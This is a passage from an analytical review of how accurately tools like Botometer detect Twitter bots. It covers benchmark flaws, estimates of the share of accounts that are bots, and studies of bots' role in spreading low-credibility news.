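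| Sample | Flagged accounts inspected | Automated, or suspected of being bots |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweeters | 121 | 5 |
| Users discussing masks (He and colleagues) | 29 | 0 |
| Users discussing vaccines (Poddar and colleagues) | 68 | 1 |
| Sample in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* | 272 | 11 |

Precision was about 4% or lower in all five checks, compared with 59% in the simulation. Some of the gap may be because bots made up less than 15% of these samples, and some because inspectors missed bots. But error rates also differ between populations. Botometer flagged more than half of the German parties' followers. If nearly all the followers were people, its false positive rate was about 50%, twenty times the rate in the simulation at the same threshold.

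Botometer flagged only 3.8% of the vaccine tweeters, even at the lower threshold of 0.5. Everyone in that sample had tweeted about vaccines, which excluded the dormant accounts that Botometer often misclassifies. The accounts in studies of low-credibility content are more like the vaccine tweeters than the party followers, because each has posted at least one link. The false positive rate in those studies is therefore probably nearer 4% than 50%, but when real bots are scarce, even 4% is enough to make people a large share of the accounts labelled as bots.

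Gallwitz and Kreil go further than their evidence allows when they say that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. They found none in a sample of 109 flagged accounts, but up to 2.7% of all the flagged accounts could still be bots (at the 95% confidence level), which would be more than 7,000 accounts. They also conclude that social bot research as a whole is "fundamentally flawed", although they tested only one detector.

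Cresci and colleagues dispute that conclusion, pointing to detectors that platforms later used to remove malicious accounts and to cases where a platform independently removed accounts that researchers had identified. These successes show that bot detection can work, but not how often it does, because a researcher can find a real network of bots and still flag many accounts that aren't bots.

Elmas used records of which accounts people looked up on Botometer as another outside check. Accounts that at least five people looked up on the same day had higher bot scores than others. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of them, against an estimated 12.9% of looked-up accounts in general. This difference hardly changed when Elmas controlled for the bot score and other characteristics, so it supports the public's suspicions more than it supports Botometer. Platforms also suspend accounts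 for reasons other than automation.

### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Developers of detectors usually report much better results than these. They train and test on benchmark datasets, shared collections of accounts labelled "bot" or "human", and their detectors often classify nearly every account correctly. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* why success on a benchmark may be weak evidence that a detector works.

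Schutzman and colleagues had planned to study harmful information and needed to remove the bots from their data. A standard program correctly classified 99% of accounts on its first try. "We assumed we'd done something wrong," Schutzman says in Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*.

To see what the program had learned, the researchers replaced it with decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. They compared these trees with the best published model for each benchmark. Accuracy here means the share of all accounts that a model labels correctly.

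| Benchmark | Questions per account | Accuracy of the small tree | Gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 2 points |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 97% | 1 point |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 5 points |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 92% | 3 points |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 8 points |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 9 points |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 22 points |

The small trees came within five points of the best model on seven of the ten benchmarks for which the researchers list a published result. The questions that worked often had nothing to do with automation. In cresci-2017, asking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters and all of them had used the word. In twibot-2020, asking whether Twitter had verified the account worked because the dataset's builders had automatically labelled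 verified accounts as human.

A model can therefore do well on a benchmark by learning how its accounts were collected. To test whether the models had learned anything else, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all the benchmarks except one and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for ten benchmarks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people that a model labels correctly, for which guessing gives 50%. The forests scored between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten benchmarks and higher on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

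This test does not measure how well Botometer itself would do on unfamiliar accounts, because the forests used only four numbers per account (counts of its followers, the accounts it followed, its tweets and the lists it was on), while Botometer uses more than 1,000 features. But Hays and colleagues got similar results when they used all the features that both datasets in each pair contained. Botometer's developers had also found that forests given far more information missed many bots from collections they had not been trained on.

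Version 4 of Botometer was meant to deal with this by training a separate forest for each type of bot. Hays and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because datasets of the same type also differ. Small decision trees identified which of seven spam-bot datasets an account came from with 97% accuracy, partly because the bots in one dataset tweeted in Italian. A forest trained on these datasets may therefore miss new spammers who differ from all seven groups.

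Hays and colleagues use small decision trees to show how little a high benchmark score proves, and they say explicitly that the trees would make poor detectors. Cresci and colleagues call the comparison with the best models unfair, because a rule trained on one dataset will naturally do well there against a general-purpose detector. This objection misses the point of the experiment, though Cresci and colleagues accept that the method can reveal biases in a dataset.

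The reply has a better argument about where those biases come from. Bots usually belong to groups that one operator creates for one purpose, so the members resemble one another. Nobody knows how many such groups exist or what the undiscovered ones look like, so dataset makers can't be blamed for failing to collect a complete and unbiased sample of bots. But this explains only the bot side of the data. The "earthquake" and "verified" shortcuts come from how researchers chose and labelled the people, and better sampling could have avoided both.

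If a complete sample of bots is impossible, that is also a reason to trust detectors less. Some bots will always differ from the labelled examples a detector was trained on, and the only way to find out how well it classifies them is to check its results in each new study. Cresci and colleagues also accept this, describing bot detection as "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and recommending manual checks even for well-established detectors.

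They also object that their critics draw conclusions about the whole field after testing only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts. Methods that look for coordinated groups do not need labels and may avoid some of these errors. This is a fair criticism of the broadest claims, but it does not show that the untested methods would pass the same tests. It also does little to defend the many studies that relied on Botometer, which is a supervised detector.

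### Combining detectors

Martini and colleagues (2021), cited by Hays and colleagues, compared three public bot detection tools on 122,884 accounts in political discussions in five Western democracies. The tools disagreed substantially about which accounts were bots. Using several detectors might help if each makes its own mistakes, but Martini and colleagues doubt that manual checks or combining tools ("triangulation") can solve the underlying problem.

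Researchers still use triangulation. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) counts an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one of several other machine-learning models flag it. In the worked example of 100,000 accounts, 15% of them bots, suppose that a second tool has the same error rates as Botometer but makes its mistakes independently. Counting only the accounts that both tools flag would leave 600 bots and about 51 people, raising precision from 59% to 92%.

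The first drawback is that the two tools together would miss 96% of the bots. The second is that their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because detectors often learn from the same datasets and use similar features. Both might misclassify an account with one old tweet, for example. The more mistakes they share, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides, and a researcher cannot measure the overlap without knowing which accounts are bots.

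*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of detectors on data from an artificial social network with 225 human accounts and 80 known bots. The bots ran four influence campaigns, on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. Software controlled them through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for gaining human followers and changing what users posted, and penalized it when the network's own bot detector suspended its accounts.

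The researchers trained two conventional detectors on standard benchmarks and also asked several language models to identify the bots. None of them labelled more than 56% of accounts correctly. One conventional detector flagged every account as a bot. Its precision was 51%, so about half the accounts in the comparison must have been bots, although bots made up only 26% of the network. Guessing would therefore have labelled about 50% of accounts correctly. In a population with 15% bots, the most accurate detector would have had a precision of about 18% at the same error rates, only slightly better than the 15% expected from picking accounts at random.

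People did somewhat better. Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots. Pooling these reports, with more weight given to participants who were more often right, gave an accuracy of 64.5%, but this weighting requires knowing which accounts are bots. Counting any reported account as a bot gave 58%. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, which suggests that human inspectors may miss bots, although these participants were ordinary users without special tools for examining accounts.

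The detectors also disagreed about which accounts were bots. La Gatta and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 between a conventional detector and one of the language models, and below 0.1 between the participants and any detector. Only one pair of detectors agreed strongly, and both flagged almost every account, so agreement between detectors can be a sign of a shared fault.

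The detectors did much better after La Gatta and colleagues retrained them on four fifths of the accounts and tested them on the rest. One conventional detector reached 72%, and a combination of detectors and human reports reached 79.5%. Such retraining is only possible once some of the bots have been identified. The same software controlled all 80 bots, so the retrained detectors may have learned patterns specific to that software and might do no better than before on another operator's bots.

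This experiment was a hard test for the detectors because the bots had been trained to evade detection, and the detector they faced on the network had the same design as one of those compared. Many bots on X are surely cruder. The experiment also left out Botometer, so it is not direct evidence about the scores in older studies.

Work on new detectors in 2026 still depends heavily on benchmarks. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) trains a language model on fifteen datasets to improve how it handles unfamiliar accounts. Eight of these datasets are among the eleven benchmarks that Hays and colleagues examined. *SAHG* (2026) presents a detector that uses the connections between accounts and tests it on newer datasets, two of which contain bots that use language models. The paper acknowledges that these newer datasets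 do not fully reflect how bots change or how platforms differ.

Researchers still use Botometer scores to study misinformation. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) scored Twitter accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer. Because earlier studies had used different thresholds, it tried every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results. On this measure, 48.5% of the accounts were classed as bots, and they produced 59.1% of the activity. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one threshold, but it does not remove false positives, because a person who scores 4.5 counts as a bot at all sixteen thresholds.

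## Estimates of how many accounts are bots

Estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that are bots range from under 5% to 43%. Several could be right at once, because they cover different groups of accounts and use different definitions. Most also come from detectors whose error rates nobody had measured on the accounts studied, and this problem is harder to correct than the differences in coverage and definition.

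### Active accounts in English

The best-known estimate, from Botometer's developers, is that 9–15% of active English-language Twitter accounts are bots. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015. They included only English-language accounts that had sent at least 200 tweets in total and averaged at least one a day during those months. This left about 14 million accounts and excluded people who mostly read.

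The two ends of the range come from different training data. A detector trained on older bots, which other researchers had caught in a trap for spammers, flagged 9% of the accounts. Detectors trained on accounts the team had labelled by hand flagged up to 15%. In each case the team chose the threshold that classified the labelled accounts most accurately. Varol and colleagues suggest that even 15% may be too low, because sophisticated bots could have fooled the labellers.

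It could also be too high. The labellers worked from examples, without precise instructions, and two of them looking at the same account agreed 75% of the time. The detector trained on older bots matched the human labels for an estimated 86% of the 14 million accounts, so it was wrong about 14% of them, which is more than the 9% it flagged. If all those errors were missed bots, the true share would be 23%. If every flagged account belonged to a person and the remaining errors were missed bots, it would be 5%. (This assumes that the 86% holds at the threshold behind the 9% estimate.)

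### Twitter's figure and Musk's

Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" in the last quarter of 2021. These users are all the accounts that logged in, or identified themselves in some other way, and used Twitter on a given day. They include people who read but never tweet, whom Botometer cannot score.

In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) described how it made the estimate. Every quarter, trained staff reviewed thousands of randomly chosen accounts, and several people judged each account independently. They could see private data that outside researchers lack, such as contact details and how the account was registered. They counted an account as false or spam if it broke any of Twitter's rules on spam and manipulation. This would include a person who spammed by hand but not an automated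 headline feed that followed the rules.

Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In May he tweeted that the deal was "on hold" until he had details supporting the 5% figure, and in July he tried to withdraw. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. Musk objected in his counterclaims that the company's reviewers looked at only 100 accounts a day. Twitter (2022) replied that this objection was an elementary statistical error.

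Twitter's daily samples added up to about 9,000 accounts a quarter, enough to measure a share of 5% to within about half a percentage point. A larger sample would not have shown whether the reviewers judged the accounts correctly. Twitter had warned investors that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

Musk's experts ran a public detection program on data that Twitter had supplied. They claimed that a third of "visible" accounts might have been false or spam in early July, and that the share among daily users was therefore at least 10%. Twitter replied that Musk's data included accounts that were not daily users and left out others that were. It also pointed out that the program had rated Musk's own account a likely bot. The first objection is sound, but one misclassified account is little evidence of the program's error rate.

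Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before a trial could test either figure. In March 2026 a jury found that he had defrauded Twitter's investors with two of his tweets about bots. Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict for the "on hold" tweet but not for the later one, which had not moved the share price. The judge wrote that a jury could conclude that Musk had "used bots as a pretext" to escape the deal. That conclusion is about Musk's conduct and does not show that Twitter's 5% was accurate. The dispute also made users more suspicious of one another. Elmas found that the sharpest spikes in public bot-checking on Botometer came around this time.

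### Twenty per cent across seven events

Ng and Carley combined data on about 200 million users who had posted about seven events, including elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films. The BotHunter detector labelled about 20% of the users as bots on average, and 43% in the US election data. Ng and Carley describe their average as consistent with Musk's public claim that at least 20% of Twitter's users were bots.

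The match only weakly supports Musk's claim, which was about Twitter's users in general, while their data cover accounts that posted about particular events. Their definition of a bot also includes every automated account, even useful ones, whereas Musk was disputing a figure for false and spam accounts.

They recommend 20% as a baseline, so that a higher share suggests that bot operators have taken an interest in an event. The 43% may reflect such interest, but elections also attract people who post all day, whom detectors tend to mistake for bots. Readers cannot tell from the percentages alone which explanation is correct.

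Ferrara's survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* averages similarly mixed figures, including 21.1% for accounts discussing the 2018 US midterm elections, about 18% for accounts involved in a 2017 campaign against Emmanuel Macron, and the range from Varol and colleagues. The result is about 12.5% of all Twitter accounts, plus or minus 2 points. None of the studies sampled from all Twitter accounts, so the narrow margin is misleading. The survey also gives 99.4% as the accuracy of the midterms study, but in the passage it quotes, the figure refers to accounts without a Botometer score, 99.4% of which Twitter had suspended.

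| Estimate from | Accounts covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | English-language accounts tweeting about daily, late 2015 | Resembling labelled bots | 9–15% |
| Twitter | Accounts using Twitter on a given day, late 2021 | Breaking rules on spam or manipulation | Under 5% |
| Musk's experts | "Visible" accounts, July 2022 | Flagged by a public program | About 33% |
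| Ng and Carley | Accounts posting about seven events | Labelled by BotHunter | About 20%, up to 43% |

### How a threshold assumes the answer

All these figures except Twitter's depend on a threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting the accounts above a threshold is circular. Researchers can pick a threshold that gives the number of bots they expect, since a lower threshold counts more accounts as bots.

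Choosing the threshold by a neutral rule does not solve the problem. To make as few mistakes as possible, a detector should flag an account when

p × P(features | bot) > (1 − p) × P(features | human)

Here p is the share of bots in the population, and the other two terms are how common the account's features are among bots and among people. Suppose the features are four times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, the detector should flag this one, because 0.5 × 4 is more than 0.5 × 1. If 15% are bots, it should not, because 0.15 × 4 is less than 0.85 × 1. The right threshold therefore depends on p, which the study is trying to measure. A researcher who keeps the default threshold is in effect assuming that the population has the same share of bots as the data used to set it.

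Estimates of the share of bots among the followers of German political parties show how unstable such counts can be. Keller and Klinger used Botometer with a threshold of 0.76 and reported that this share rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil tried to replicate the study in May 2019 with the same tool and threshold, they got 51.8%. With the more usual threshold of 0.5, they would have reported 67%.

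In these results, the number of followers flagged as bots rose from about 83,000 to 270,000 while the total number of followers fell. A change in the detector is a more likely explanation than an increase in bots, since Gallwitz and Kreil found no social bots among the flagged accounts they inspected. Version 3 of Botometer changed how scores were calculated in 2018, so a score of 0.76 may not have meant the same thing in both years. More of the followers may also have stopped tweeting by 2019, which tends to raise Botometer scores.

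### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Gallwitz and Kreil think tools like Botometer are unlikely to be of any use for estimating how many accounts are bots. The circularity argument doesn't quite establish this, because a researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count at any threshold, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests.

The correction uses two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of people whom the detector leaves unflagged, so 1 − specificity is the false positive rate. The flagged accounts are a mixture of bots and people:

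flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the standard correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector flags 10% of accounts, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, the true prevalence is 0.05 / 0.45, or 11%. Other error rates give very different answers for the same 10%:

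| Sensitivity | 1% of people flagged | 5% of people flagged | 9% of people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

If a researcher knows only that the error rates lie somewhere in this table, the share of accounts that are bots could be anywhere from 1% to 47%. In the middle cell, lowering the false positive rate by just one point, from 5% to 4%, raises the estimate from 11% to 13%, and increasing it to 6% lowers the estimate to 9%. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within one point would require about 1,800 accounts known to belong to people, drawn from the population under study.

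Correcting a bot estimate with error rates measured on a different population can give absurd results. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test at the 0.76 threshold, Botometer detected 20% of bots and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of humans. Correcting for these rates raises the estimated share of bots among German party followers in 2017 from the 9.9% flagged to 42%. The same test's rates for German politicians (10% and about 5.6%) raise it to 98%. For 2019, when 51.8% of followers were flagged, the first pair of rates gives an impossible estimate of more than 280%. Botometer's error rates must therefore have been different for the followers than for the test accounts.

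The estimate from Varol and colleagues has a similar problem. On their labelled accounts, the detector flagged 15% of the people and missed 11% of the bots. With those rates, a flagged share of 15% corresponds to no bots at all, and 9% corresponds to minus 8%. This doesn't mean that Twitter had no bots, because the false positive rate among the 14 million accounts was probably lower than in the labelled sample. The team had deliberately labelled equal numbers of accounts from every part of the score range, so the sample contained many more borderline cases than Twitter did. The corrected estimate depends on how much lower the rate was, which is unknown.

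Researchers can avoid using a detector by labelling a random sample of accounts by hand, as Twitter did. He et al. did this in their study of the mask debate and found no bots among 500 accounts. If they labelled these correctly, bots made up at most about 0.6% of the accounts in that debate (with 95% confidence). But outside researchers cannot see Twitter's private data, so they may miss bots that its reviewers would catch.

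### X since the change of owner

A change in the share of accounts that are bots is easier to measure than the share itself. A detector that misjudges the share can still show whether it has risen, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison to check whether Musk had kept his promise to "defeat the spam bots", using samples of English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023.

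Researchers looked for coordinated Twitter accounts in three ways. They searched for accounts that posted at least three identical hashtags in the same order, reposted unusually similar material or were active in the same half-hour periods. Each method identified roughly 4,000 accounts out of 3.1 million. On all three measures, the number of posts per day from these accounts did not change significantly after Musk bought Twitter.

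With a threshold from earlier research, the activity measure classed 48% of active accounts as coordinated. Hickey and colleagues chose a stricter threshold that classed 21% as coordinated, which they considered "much more reasonable". Their expectation about prevalence thus helped to set the threshold, as Gallwitz and Kreil would predict. This matters less in a comparison over time, and the results were broadly similar with other thresholds.

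Some of these accounts may have been authentic. The activity measure picked out the official account of the National Basketball Association. The largest cluster it found often posted about the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, and genuine campaigners on the war might well act together.

Hickey and colleagues also compared Botometer scores for 100 random accounts from before the purchase and 100 from after it. The later group scored significantly higher. When they sampled by post instead, which gives more weight to accounts that post often, the difference was not significant. Because the samples were so small, these results are better evidence that the number of bots did not fall sharply than that it rose. The data end in June 2023, so they cannot show how many bots X has in 2026.

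Some newer figures come from companies that analyse social media for signs of manipulation. One of them, Cyabra, studied the 2026 race for governor of Georgia. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports that Cyabra classed as many as one in four replies on X as coming from inauthentic accounts during periods that included debate week. Cyabra's method is not public, so nobody outside the company can estimate its error rates or correct the figure for them. The figure is also a peak, and it measures the share of replies, so the share of accounts that were inauthentic could be much smaller. Cyabra also reported that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, but it did not establish who ran them.

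## Observational studies of who spread low-credibility content on Twitter

A few busy accounts can send more links than thousands of quiet ones, so even an accurate count of Twitter's bots would not show how much unreliable news they spread. Shao and colleagues tried to measure the spread directly and concluded that bots played a "disproportionate role" in circulating articles from low-credibility sources during and after the 2016 US presidential campaign. Other researchers, using different data, have considered ordinary users, prominent accounts or Twitter's ranking of tweets more important.

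### What Shao and colleagues found

Shao and colleagues used Hoaxy, an Indiana University program that downloads new articles from a list of websites and collects the tweets that link to them. Between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, they collected all 13.6 million public tweets linking to articles from the 120 low-credibility sites on their list. For comparison, they collected 1.1 million tweets linking to 15,053 articles by fact-checkers.

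Most of the low-credibility articles got little attention, but a few spread very widely. More than 30,000 tweets shared a fabricated story that accused Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman of occult rituals. The more popular an article was, the more its tweets came from a small group of accounts, although one would expect the opposite if more people were sharing it. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times. Hardly anyone would do that by hand, so the repetition is good evidence of some automation, and this evidence does not depend on Botometer.

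The researchers then used Botometer to score two groups of accounts, counting any account that scored above 0.5 as a bot. In the random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, Botometer labelled 54 out of 915 (6%) as bots. Among the superspreaders, here the 1,000 accounts that had posted the most links, it could score 961 and labelled 33% of those as bots.

According to the published article, the 6% of accounts labelled as bots sent 31% of "all tweets linking to low-credibility content". The supplement to the preprint by Shao and colleagues shows that this is 31% of the tweets by accounts in the random sample, not of all 13.6 million tweets.

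They also looked at how the likely bots behaved:

- **Early sharing.** For the 1,000 most viral articles, likely bots made up a larger share of the accounts tweeting in the first few seconds than later in the first hour.
- **Mentions.** Accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention or reply to users with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim that illegal immigrants had cast millions of votes.
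- **Retweets by people.** Likely humans did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people.

Shao and colleagues checked whether bots pretended to be in swing states, where the election was close, and found that they did not. If anything, the bots' stated locations were more often in non-swing states.

### How many of the 54 accounts were bots

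A detector that wrongly flags 3% of people would flag about 27 of 915 accounts even if none were bots, which is half of the 54 that Botometer flagged. Nobody has measured Botometer's false positive rate for people who shared these articles. The rate was probably a little under 4% among the vaccine tweeters discussed earlier, but they were a different group. The table shows how much the rate matters.

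| People wrongly flagged | Expected false positives | Real bots among the 54 | Share of the sample's tweets sent by those bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 45 | 26% |
| 3% | 27 | 27 | 15% |
| 4% | 37 | 17 | 10% |
| 6% | 55 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the real bots and the wrongly flagged people were equally active, which they may not have been. If the wrongly flagged people were the busiest campaigners, the real bots sent fewer tweets than the table shows. If they were mostly people who rarely tweeted, the real bots could have sent nearly all of the 31%. The table also leaves out any bots that Botometer missed. Inspecting the 54 accounts by hand would have narrowed the range considerably.

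The 31% is also uncertain because it comes from only 54 accounts, which averaged 66 links each, while the other 861 averaged nine. About 1.35 million accounts shared links to the 120 sites, so a random sample of a thousand would usually include at most one or two of the thousand busiest. Whether the sample included one could change the result a lot.

The 6% estimate could also be too low if Twitter had suspended many bots before they could be scored. Botometer could not score 85 of the 1,000 sampled accounts because they were suspended, deleted or private. If all 85 were bots, and Botometer was right about the 54 accounts it classified as bots, the true share would be about 14%.

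A false positive rate of 3% or 4% cannot explain why Botometer flagged 33% of superspreaders. If most of the flagged accounts belonged to people, Botometer must have been much more likely to mistake very active sharers for bots than less active ones. Shao and colleagues tested for this by comparing the bot scores of 11,190 accounts with their activity, and found no correlation (r = −0.007).

This check rules out a general tendency to give busy accounts higher scores. It is weaker evidence about the superspreaders, who were the most active 0.07% or so of the accounts sharing these links. They also differed from the general population in what they posted. Christian Grimme, a researcher at the University of Münster, makes this point in Science Media Center Germany's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation*, a collection of outside experts' comments on the study. Botometer takes the content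 of tweets into account, so the result could mean that bots spread more disinformation, or that Botometer is more likely to label accounts as bots because of what they share. (Grimme's research group is openly sceptical of the focus on bots.)

Two other observations in the study fit either explanation. The 54 accounts labelled as bots posted only four of the sample's 598 tweets linking to fact-checks, but partisan people might ignore fact-checks too. Shao and colleagues point out that none of the ten accounts that retweeted the most articles at the core of the network identified itself as a bot. They offer this as an example of how deceptive such bots can be, but accounts run by people wouldn't identify themselves as bots either.

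The finding about retweets depends even more on the bot labels being correct. If many of the retweeted accounts labelled as bots were really people, the finding mainly shows that people retweet one another.

### Whether bots caused the later spread

Shao and colleagues suggest that early sharing by bots exposes many users to an article and so makes it more likely to go viral. They rightly call this a conjecture, because their timing analysis covers only the 1,000 most viral articles. If bots were just as active in the first seconds of articles that nobody else shared, their presence would not explain why some articles went viral.

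Few people can react to a new article within seconds, so the timing is fairly good evidence that software posted some of the early tweets. It is poor evidence that those tweets had any effect, because a program that tweets every new headline from a site will always be among the first to share an article, whether or not the article later becomes popular.

A second argument for the influence of bots comes from comparing low-credibility articles. Across these articles, the number of tweets by likely humans increased more than proportionally with the number by likely bots. For example, an article with twice as many bot tweets as another might have three times as many human tweets. Shao and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that bots amplify articles, and they did not find it for fact-checks.

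However, this pattern means only that bots sent a smaller share of the tweets about popular articles. That would be expected if bots prompted people to share an article and those people prompted others, but also if bots promoted nearly everything a site published and people decided which articles to spread. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar articles that differed only in how much early support they got from bots, ideally with that support assigned at random.

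Shao and colleagues suggest that bot operators mentioned influential users in the hope that those users would share the articles with their followers, but the analysis does not show how often they did. A human supporter might also mention Trump 19 times, so the repetition alone does not show that an account is automated.

### The choice of sites and the robustness checks

Both the full list of sites and the stricter one included Breitbart and *The Onion*. Including *The Onion* is the smaller problem when judging the role of bots. The accounts that shared it most actively had lower bot scores than those promoting other popular sites on the list, so including it probably made bots look less important.

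Breitbart matters more because it had a large audience of real conservatives. A study that includes its readers is partly a study of partisan news, and Botometer may be most likely to misjudge very active partisans. But Shao and colleagues only began tracking Breitbart in December 2016, so links to it cannot have affected their results for the months before the election.

The researchers got similar results with the stricter set of sites, which still accounted for almost four fifths of the tweets. They also varied the bot-score threshold and the activity level that defined a superspreader, and they report that no single large source drove the findings. These checks make it unlikely that the results come from an arbitrary choice of sites or cut-offs. They don't test Botometer itself, because every version of the analysis uses the same scores. If Botometer gives hyperactive partisans high scores,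 that would affect every version.

Ordinary news would be a more useful comparison than fact-checks, which are an unusual kind of article with a small and particular audience. Bots ignored fact-checks, but this does not show that they favour unreliable news over news in general. Shao and colleagues say that a preliminary analysis found less bot support for mainstream media, but that the question needs more work.

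Later studies examined particular topics. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* (2023) reports that a small number of bots produced a disproportionate amount of the Twitter discussion and generally spread lower-quality news than humans did. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2023) compared the bot scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of accounts behind different kinds of tweets. The median daily average was 0.25 for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 0.22 for vaccine tweets overall, a small but statistically significant difference.

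### False news with the bots removed

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied individual claims instead of websites. They took claims that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed, and searched Twitter for replies that linked to the fact-checkers' sites. They traced each reply back to the tweet it answered and that tweet's retweets, which together form a cascade. The study covers about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

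Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims spread further and faster than true ones. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. When the researchers controlled for the author's followers, activity, account age and verification, false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted. They suggest that novelty is part of the reason, since false claims differed more from what users had recently seen and drew more surprised replies.

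To see whether bots were responsible, the researchers removed every account flagged by a bot detector and analysed the rest. False news still spread further and faster than true news. When they put the bots back, both kinds spread faster, by roughly the same amount. The result held when they used other thresholds or a second detector, or left out every cascade started by a bot. They concluded that false news spreads more than true news because people are more likely to share it.

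This is consistent with the 31% figure, because bots can send a large share of false news without being the reason it spreads more than true news. Suppose that people send 100 tweets about a true claim and 600 about a false one, and that bots double both numbers. Bots then send half of the tweets about the false claim, but it gets six times as many tweets as the true one with or without them.

The detector probably doesn't explain the different conclusions, since Vosoughi and colleagues mainly used an early version of Botometer. Shao and colleagues point to two differences in method. One is that fact-checkers examine only a small part of what low-credibility sites publish. Vosoughi and colleagues had partly dealt with this by asking three students to check claims that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical across 13,240 more cascades. But a claim still had to attract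 some attention to be included, so their data may miss the many articles shared almost only by bots.

Shao and colleagues also object that Vosoughi and colleagues did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people. This seems only half right, because Vosoughi and colleagues removed all flagged accounts, not just those that started cascades. But people who retweeted a claim because a bot had put it in their feeds stayed in the data, as did any bots that the detector missed. Vosoughi and colleagues' study is good evidence that the detected bots did not favour false claims over true ones, but weaker evidence about how far bots increased the spread of both.

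### Bots and verified accounts

Even if bots send many tweets, other users may pay them little attention. In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) examined who got retweeted during the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017 (discussed by about 630,000 users) and the start of the Yellow Vests protests in France in late 2018 (about 880,000 users). They collected tweets by hashtag and classified the accounts with their own detector.

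About four in ten accounts counted as unverified bots and nearly six in ten as humans. Less than 1% were "media" accounts, which the detector had flagged as bot-like but Twitter had verified as authentic and of public interest. They included news organisations, journalists and public figures. On average, media accounts received by far the most retweets, even after the researchers controlled for follower counts. Unverified bots received only slightly more retweets than humans.

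The paper's title can mislead readers, because the detector classed the "verified accounts" as automated. Some of them are bots by the broad definition that Cresci and colleagues use, such as a newspaper's automatic feed. The paper mainly compares prominent and obscure accounts with bot-like behaviour, so it is unsurprising that journalists and politicians get more retweets.

The 40% figure also suggests that the detector flagged many ordinary users. González-Bailón and De Domenico acknowledge that how accurately such detectors classify new kinds of data is an open problem. If many of the "bots" were people, that might explain why the "bots" received only slightly more retweets than the "humans".

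The study measured retweets per account. In total, unverified bots produced more content and interacted with more people than media accounts did, because there were so many more of them. The paper also covers protest news in general, not false news specifically, and it notes that verified accounts can spread falsehoods too.

The papers' findings on influence conflict less than their titles do. Shao and colleagues also found that the most retweeted accounts in their network were unlikely to be bots.

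| Study | Tweets examined | Accounts labelled as bots | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Links to 120 low-credibility sites | 6% of sharers, 33% of superspreaders | Share of tweets sent by bots |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Fact-checked claims | Removed, then restored | Difference in spread between true and false claims |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Hashtags about two political crises | About 40% | Retweets received per account |

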